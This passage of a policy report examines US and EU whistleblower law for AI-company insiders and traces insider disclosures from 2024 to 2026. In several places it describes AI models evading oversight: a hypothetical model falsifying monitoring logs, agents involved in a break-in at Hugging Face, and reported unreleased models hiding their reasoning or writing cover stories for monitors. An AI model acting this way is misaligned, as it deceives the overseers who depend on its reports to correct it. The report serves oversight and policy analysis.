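The administration has also tried to stop states from filling the gap, so far without much legal effect. Only Congress can clearly displace state law across the country, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump issued an order in December 2025 as a substitute for that freeze. It set up a group of Justice Department lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. According to the order, state laws sometimes regulate beyond their own borders and so interfere with interstate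 commerce.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists these steps and notes that none is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel a state law. No court has settled the matter. The closest case was in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a law on AI discrimination, but the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any ruling.

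These moves can still influence a legislature that doesn't want to spend years in court. They have not stopped California from applying SB 53, or New York and Illinois from preparing to apply their own laws.

Some opponents of state regulation want a strong federal law instead. Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, told Mission Local that he didn't regret signing it and wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident. The country's governors suggested a similar division of work in November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, they want the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope and states to govern how AI is used in areas they already supervise. Under that division, frontier training would most naturally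 fall to the federal government, which currently has no general disclosure duty to enforce.

### The White House Accord and the President's position

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reads the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

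The accord covers training, which most of the state laws' incident rules do not clearly do. But companies report the results only internally, up to the board. None of the four layers requires a report to the government or the public, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no means of enforcement. In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, warned that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

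The promises could gain some legal weight indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a developer skipped the checks and its model then harmed someone, the victim's lawyers could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful company does.

Officials and the companies added dates to the commitments on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by the January date. The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, if the company discloses what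 it has done.

Trump has shown no sign of accepting binding rules. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" on September 14, two days after several AI executives endorsed slower development. He also said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of the month.

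In November Trump told a summit of Pacific nations in Shenzhen that people must watch AI and be careful with it, but that the United States opposed any strict regulation and would not allow it (Excélsior, *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta" de la IA*, 2026). A "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which he announced on October 4, is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Its report is due within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

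Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate leaders promise comprehensive AI legislation, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. If Trump vetoed a reporting bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting and every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

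## What the law lets insiders say

No general federal law requires developers to report alarming model behaviour seen in training, so officials may first hear of it from an employee. Whether that employee can speak safely depends on the contracts they signed, whom they tell, and often whether what they saw breaks a law.

### Contracts and equity

Staff at AI developers usually sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal the company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, can go further because it can cover opinions, as well as facts that are already public. Both can last long after the job ends.

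OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earned gradually. Until May 2024, its exit documents let it cancel equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so outsiders could not count how many former employees were silent because of it.

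Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox reported the terms on May 17, 2024. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity.

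Altman's assurance is less comforting than it sounds, since a threat like this works best when the company never has to carry it out. If an employee signs to protect $2 million and then stays silent, there is no dispute for anyone to notice. OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, not because of a court or regulator, and that coverage began only because someone was willing to risk the money.

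In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. Later laws and bills have adopted much of the letter, but the American ones leave out the last request.

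### When the danger breaks no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a law. That works well for fraud or toxic dumping, which is usually illegal, but badly when a model learns in training to deceive its monitors, because a developer can lawfully train such a model and, in most cases, lawfully keep quiet about it.

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law for private companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, but it doesn't cover a private developer's staff. Sayidali and colleagues write that federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most warnings about AI fall outside those categories. They also write that most states protect only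 reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. An engineer in a developer's New York office may therefore be better protected when reporting a dangerous model than a colleague in San Francisco.

When a legislature decides that developers need not report some kind of event, it also makes it harder for an employee to report the company's silence as a violation. California officials interpreted the reporting duty as not covering the Hugging Face break-in, and that reading also affects what staff can safely call illegal. It doesn't settle whether an employee is protected, because the employee usually needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

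### Whom SB 53 protects

With SB 53, California tried to address dangers that break no law, in a separate chapter of the state's Labor Code. Under the text AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents those disclosures.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests whether a model deceives its monitors should qualify, because a model deceiving its developer is one of the four kinds of incident. A security engineer who guards the model's parameters should also qualify, because parameter theft can be an incident too.

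Many other people who see a model before release don't qualify. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, lists contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address these risks. Data workers who attack models with hostile prompts would be excluded if they work as contractors. The chapter also doesn't specify whether someone remains a covered employee after leaving, which matters because companies present exit agreements when people leave.

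Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. There is a case for a narrow group, because safety staff are best able to tell a dangerous result from an ordinary failed test, and an attorney general with few AI specialists might struggle with reports from thousands of engineers. But job title is a poor guide to what someone has seen, and the engineers who keep a training cluster running may read more of the agents' messages than anyone on the safety team.

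### Which beliefs qualify

A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, public reports, incident reports and false statements.

The danger must be extreme. Catastrophic risk is defined nearly as it is in the rest of SB 53, so the employee must be concerned about a disaster that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Luskin calls this standard unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects companies to dispute every phrase. She slightly overstates the burden when she suggests that employees would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material, because the statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that it is. But an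 employee who has seen a model falsify one log would still struggle to explain in court how that leads to a disaster on that scale.

The danger provision covers more models than the reporting rules do. It refers to "foundation models", which are general-purpose models of any size, instead of frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from a half-trained model that has used only 6 × 10^25 operations, or from a smaller model that will never reach 10^26, even though the company might have no duty to report an incident involving either model.

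The violation provision applies even when there is no danger. A large developer must follow its own published framework, so an employee who sees managers ignore it can report that. This provision will probably be the more useful of the two in practice, but it also gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a precise promise gives employees something definite to report.

SB 53 excludes some government work from both provisions. Lawful federal activity can't count as a catastrophic risk. Luskin objects that lawful activity can still kill people, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. Under another clause, SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a developer adapted a model for a classified project, a secrecy clause in the contract could override an employee's right to report what the model did.

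### Who may receive the report

The chapter protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the US Attorney General. The natural reading is California's, because SB 53 elsewhere requires the attorney general to report to the state's Legislature, and the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. Luskin also doubts whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", and that question is harder to answer.

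The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although developers send their incident reports there and any member of the public may do the same. An employee who used the office's public form would have to rely on other laws for protection. The list also omits journalists, outside researchers and victims. If a covered employee at OpenAI had recognised the company's agents in July 2026 and called Hugging Face to warn it, this chapter would not have protected the call.

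SB 53 would not have protected Kokotajlo's right to criticise OpenAI in public, because its ban on restrictive contracts covers only those that block a protected disclosure. A developer could ask departing staff to promise never to criticise the company in public and still comply with this part of SB 53, as long as the agreement allowed reports to officials and managers. Other employment laws might limit such an agreement.

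### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must then send monthly updates on its investigation and response to the person who made the report, so it needs a way to write to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a numbered mailbox.

Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone the report accuses. This could help when news of a problem stops at the on-call staff, as it did with OpenAI's message board. But the break-in happened two weeks after the June 27 alert. Even if an employee had used such a channel on the day of the alert, the company could have waited until late September to show the report to its directors.

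Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but to be protected from retaliation they need reasonable cause, which is harder to show. They could therefore make a proper anonymous report and still be unprotected if managers worked out who wrote it. Managers could often do this, for example when only four people ran the experiment being reported.

### Proving retaliation

A dismissed employee rarely has written proof of the employer's reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

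SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employee to win. She must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that her protected report contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

The rule helps only people whose reports qualify. A complaint about child safety alone would probably not meet the definition of catastrophic risk, so the rule might not have helped the OpenAI executive even if she had been a covered employee.

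An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. In a long lawsuit against a company with billions of dollars, an early order could help the employee more than a judgment three years later.

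SB 53 is much vaguer about what a successful employee can recover. It lets courts award legal fees but doesn't mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and Luskin expects further litigation over this. The $1 million penalty that the attorney general can seek doesn't apply to its whistleblower chapter, and SB 53 doesn't stop a company from sending the dispute to private arbitration.

### Three people report the same model

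Suppose the hypothetical model described earlier has finished training with 1.05 × 10^26 operations and has begun to falsify the logs that its developer's monitoring software reads. The developer is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. It promised in its framework to suspend internal use if monitoring fails, but managers let staff keep using the model.

A safety evaluator reports the false logs to the attorney general. She is a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of deception, and the attorney general is on the list of people she can tell. She might struggle to connect the false logs to a catastrophe, but she has good reason to believe that the company has broken its framework. If the company dismisses her six weeks later in a reorganisation, it will have to prove that it would have done so without her report. The framework applies to frontier models, and a month earlier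 the model had used less than 10^26 operations, too few to count as one. Her position would have been weaker then because she would have had to rely more on showing danger.

An engineer who maintains the training cluster sees the same logs and also writes to the attorney general. He isn't a covered employee, so he relies mainly on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute. It protects employees in any role who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. They can report it to a government or law-enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people who aren't covered employees, including when they report violations of SB 53 itself.

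The engineer's protection may therefore depend on how he words the letter. The general statute should protect him if he writes that the company has broken its published framework, but it probably won't if he writes only that the model is dangerous and somebody ought to look at it, because then he hasn't alleged a violation. A lawyer would tell him to read the framework first, but he may not have thought of calling one.

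He does have some advantages under the general statute, which would let him write to the Office of Emergency Services and applies the same two-stage burden of proof. Luskin adds that California courts already let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. She thinks this gives AI staff significant rights without SB 53's near-impossible conditions.

A second evaluator gives the logs to a journalist. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists journalists among those who may receive a report. The company can dismiss her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and may sue her. If she had also reported to the attorney general, that report would remain protected, but the leak would give the company the independent reason for dismissal that it must prove by law, which can weaken her protection.

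Developers have legitimate reasons to want some limit here, since a transcript can contain hacking details and an evaluator under stress may not know which lines to remove. But neither California law makes any allowance for an employee who reported to officials first and saw nothing happen, the situation the signatories of the 2024 letter had in mind.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would cover more than frontier developers, because it defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays for the person's work.

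The bill might still leave outside testers unprotected. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was not its investigators' employer under this definition. If OpenAI had responded to an unwelcome disclosure by refusing to work with them again, the bill would probably not have protected them. For evaluators embedded in a company, protection against that company could depend on who pays them.

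The bill covers three subjects. The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. The second is a violation of federal law connected with AI. This currently adds little for someone worried about a training run, because no general federal duty applies to the developer. The third, and the most important for frontier models, is a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

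Sayidali and colleagues regard that last provision as the bill's defining feature because it covers dangers that aren't illegal. They point out that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe, so an employee would not have to foresee 50 deaths to be protected. As an example, they write that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body.

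Their summary doesn't mention that the wording only protects reports of the company's failure to respond to a danger. On the day an evaluator discovers the danger, the company hasn't failed to respond yet. A reasonable belief would be enough, so someone who had seen managers dismiss earlier warnings could probably report at once. An employee who went to Congress before telling a manager would be taking a bigger risk, which is the wrong incentive when an incident is moving fast.

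The bill protects disclosures to regulators, law-enforcement agencies, the US Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, and managers and others in the company who can deal with the problem. Like SB 53, it does not list the press or the public.

An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court, with a jury, if the secretary reached no final decision within 180 days. Someone who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer on $400,000 a year who lost 18 months' pay would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. SB 53 does not specify remedies in this much detail.

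Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports a six-year limit for filing a claim, but the bill also bars lawsuits filed more than three years after the employee knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. The shorter limit would apply to most people who are dismissed, since they know when they lost their job. The first complaint to the Secretary of Labor may be due within 90 days, because the bill borrows its procedure from an aviation law with that deadline.

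### What the ban on waivers would change

No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive the rights the bill creates, and a company could not force an employee into arbitration before they sought relief. Senator Grassley bases his case for the bill partly on such contracts. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to severance and non-disclosure agreements that allegedly discourage current and former employees from approaching the federal government.

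The ban would probably not have solved Kokotajlo's problem. The bill forbids retaliation for giving information to officials or managers, but OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to promise silence towards everyone. A company could still offer money for a promise not to criticise it in public. If it cancelled a former employee's equity because they had written to a senator, they would have a much better claim under the bill, which covers discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment.

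Securities law deals with such contracts more directly. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalise a company for the agreement itself, even if the company never retaliates against anyone. Grassley's bill gives no agency a similar power over AI developers, so an unlawful clause could keep deterring people until one of them challenged it. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to expand the bill, praise the SEC's rules for targeting the tactics companies use to buy silence. More broadly, they argue that the bill doesn't yet address the full range of pressures on AI insiders.

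Under securities law, the SEC can also pay a whistleblower a share of the penalties it collects, which for a large fraud could exceed the equity the person stood to lose. Grassley's bill offers no reward. Legal 500 notes that the False Claims Act might sometimes provide one, because it lets a person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. The Act would apply if a developer had defrauded a federal customer, perhaps by lying about a model's safeguards to win a contract.

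AI staff can already use two federal whistleblower laws, but only to report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects whistleblowers from retaliation regardless of how much harm they report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report to Congress or federal regulators, and its remedies include back pay and reinstatement. An evaluator could use these laws if a developer had misled investors about a dangerous model, but would find it much harder to identify a violation if the developer had told investors nothing about the model.

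### The bill's chances

The bill has been pending in the U.S. Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions since 2025. Twenty-two organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

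In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, which saves weeks by skipping the usual debate and vote. Any single senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* explains in its account of another AI bill. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5. Since one objection would be enough, the failure is little evidence of how many senators oppose the bill.

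The defence bill offered the best remaining chance to pass the whistleblower protections in 2026. On December 1, Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were still circulating text for it, but the proposals described in their article concerned chip exports. If Congress adjourns without passing the protections in some form, the whistleblower bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats, including several of the bill's original supporters, will then control both chambers, but Grassley will no longer chair a committee.

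### Europe

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people than either California law. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. Since August 2, 2026, the directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations.

The directive also protects some people who go to the press. They may disclose a breach publicly if they reported it to the authorities and got no appropriate response in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to think it poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. They may also do so if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. If the second evaluator worked in Dublin and the AI Act applied to her employer's model, she would therefore have a real chance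 of keeping her job.

| | SB 53, employee chapter | Labor Code 1102.5 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees in any role | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants |
| Subject | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violation of a law or regulation | Security lapses, federal violations, failure to respond to a specific danger | Breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act |
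| Outside recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities | Government and law-enforcement agencies | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Competent authorities |
| Journalists | No | No | No | Under conditions |

The directive still covers only reports of breaches of EU law. If the AI Act doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company, as the plainest reading suggests, an employee who reports that model's behaviour may have no breach to allege. To be protected, however, the employee would only need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the directive's scope, and the Commission's broad reading of the act would help to establish those grounds.

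The AI Office opened its reporting tool for insiders in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask the sender questions without learning the sender's identity. An engineer in San Francisco can use it too, and his report could be useful if it concerned a model on sale in Europe. But an American court would not apply the directive if the company dismissed him, so his main protection would be anonymity.

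### Companies' own policies

An employee deciding whether to speak will probably look first at the company's own policy. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the dispute over its exit agreements. When the Future of Life Institute graded developers in the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one to have published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 has since required large developers to have an anonymous channel and to tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't make them publish the channel's rules.

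Without a published reporting policy, outsiders can't tell who investigates a report, whether contractors may make one, or what the company does when the accused person runs the safety team. Job candidates can't compare developers' rules before they sign a contract. A published policy wouldn't prove that the reporting channel works, but a company that broke it would be breaking a public promise.

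## What insiders have revealed, and what they cannot

Since 2024, employees of AI developers have spoken out often enough to show what outsiders can expect to learn from them. They have revealed a good deal about how the companies treat their staff, how they handle security and whether they keep their promises, but very little about particular training runs or how a named model behaved during one.

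### Contracts and promises, 2024 and 2025

Jan Leike, co-head of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week. The team had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he also complained of a shortage of computing power, although OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its total. Because the promise contained a number, reporters could check the complaint, and Fortune later reported that the team never got its share. By late August, Fortune (2024) could name eight more people who had left.

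The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June, and the facts in it concerned contracts. Sayidali and colleagues quote the signatories' complaint that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. The signatories described dangers in general terms and gave no example of an alarming test result, which is consistent with their statement that they weren't free to give one.

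In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and ask permission before talking to federal officials. OpenAI said its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already dropped the non-disparagement terms. The insiders were alleging a breach of an existing rule, which the SEC could enforce. Senator Grassley took an interest in the complaint and introduced his whistleblower bill ten months later.

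Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in January 2025 that the laboratories were taking a risky gamble, according to Fortune (2025). His warning was mainly a judgement about the whole industry.

### Three departures in early 2026

The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had raised her objections inside the company. Outsiders learned of them in February, when the Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica, as KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* notes. OpenAI denied that her objections were connected to her dismissal. Even on her account, the dispute was about a product decision, not anything a model had done in training.

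Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in the New York Times the same week that she had resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Readers already knew about the advertisements. Hitzig added a prediction, reported by Tech Brew (2026), that OpenAI would break those promises once it depended on the income.

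Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he named no particular decisions that outsiders could investigate.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On X he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views.

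Outsiders could partly check Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed, because some of them replied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He also conceded that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another senior researcher there, backed the thread in a personal capacity.

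Coxon had less to report about conduct. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to win would do later. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. An investigator treating his posts as a formal complaint would have had no incident, training run or date to look into.

According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, his resignation still drew a broader political response than earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and some of the lawmakers who responded seldom comment on AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that week asking for details of what its agents had done. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company would keep testing its models aggressively and was interested in working with the industry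 on the pace of releases.

The timing probably explains much of this. METR had published its findings on the Hugging Face attack two weeks earlier, and the news about DSEwiki was four days old. Readers therefore had concrete incidents in mind when Coxon told them to worry, which gave his judgement more weight. Coxon himself said that METR's report had shocked him.

### Emails that executives had already read

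Three weeks later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-ins. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no new safeguards.

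The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so this is better evidence than an unsupported recollection. OpenAI replied that it took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised that it needed to move faster.

Some outside security researchers also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned Of Security Gaps, Company Ignored Them* reports that the company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July and told OpenAI. OpenAI's head of information security later apologised and paid $6,500. In September a second group found a flaw that could expose ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device, and its report reached the right team only after one of the researchers contacted people he knew at OpenAI. These cases make it easier to believe that warnings got lost, but they involved ordinary software flaws and don't confirm that OpenAI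 watched its models too loosely.

### The October dismissals and David Robinson

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

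All three had been arguing for more openness. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that staff at AI companies spent part of the summer discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to pursue designs that stop people from reading a model's reasoning, and he took the idea to a board member and a senior executive. Korbak warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. Wang signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

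On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation, had the three researchers unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's inquiry. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

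The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that managers told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says they cited her access to an executive's email, though OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. The leaders also denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

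OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge which side is right. Details were also missing in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on October 8, asking the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI agreed that preserving this ability needs an industry-wide commitment. It later announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, but METR said the company had redacted some of the findings.

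David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same month. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, including Astra's system card. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture broken. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he mainly objected to releasing systems and then fixing their problems afterwards. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

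Robinson's most specific claim, about hiring, was that in three and a half years he had never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft safe or nuclear reactors from melting down. In a reply that thezvi quotes, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct".

Few people can have known more about Astra's test results than Robinson, yet he criticised how OpenAI works. He may already have put the alarming results in the card, and he may still owe the company confidentiality about anything he left out.

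### Claims about unreleased models

Two more disclosures followed in November. After OpenAI announced that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, five people told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns about the company's security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. AsiaOne published the report as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

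*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources inside and outside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to the sources, some of those models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources also described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the company and whether to train new ones at all.

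OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and mentioned that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. That delay, which the company itself disclosed, is one of the few new facts about a training run to come out of any of these cases.

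The claim about cover stories is the closest insiders have come to reporting alarming behaviour in unreleased models. But the article gives no model, test or rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happened. The claim is consistent with what the companies had already published, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought. The sources may have been describing that behaviour or something considerably worse.

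### Sorting the disclosures

The table classifies each case by the most specific new information that outsiders got from it. It leaves out Kokotajlo's exit agreement, which would count as conduct.

| When | Who spoke | To whom | Most specific new information | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Public | His team lacked the compute OpenAI had promised | Conduct |
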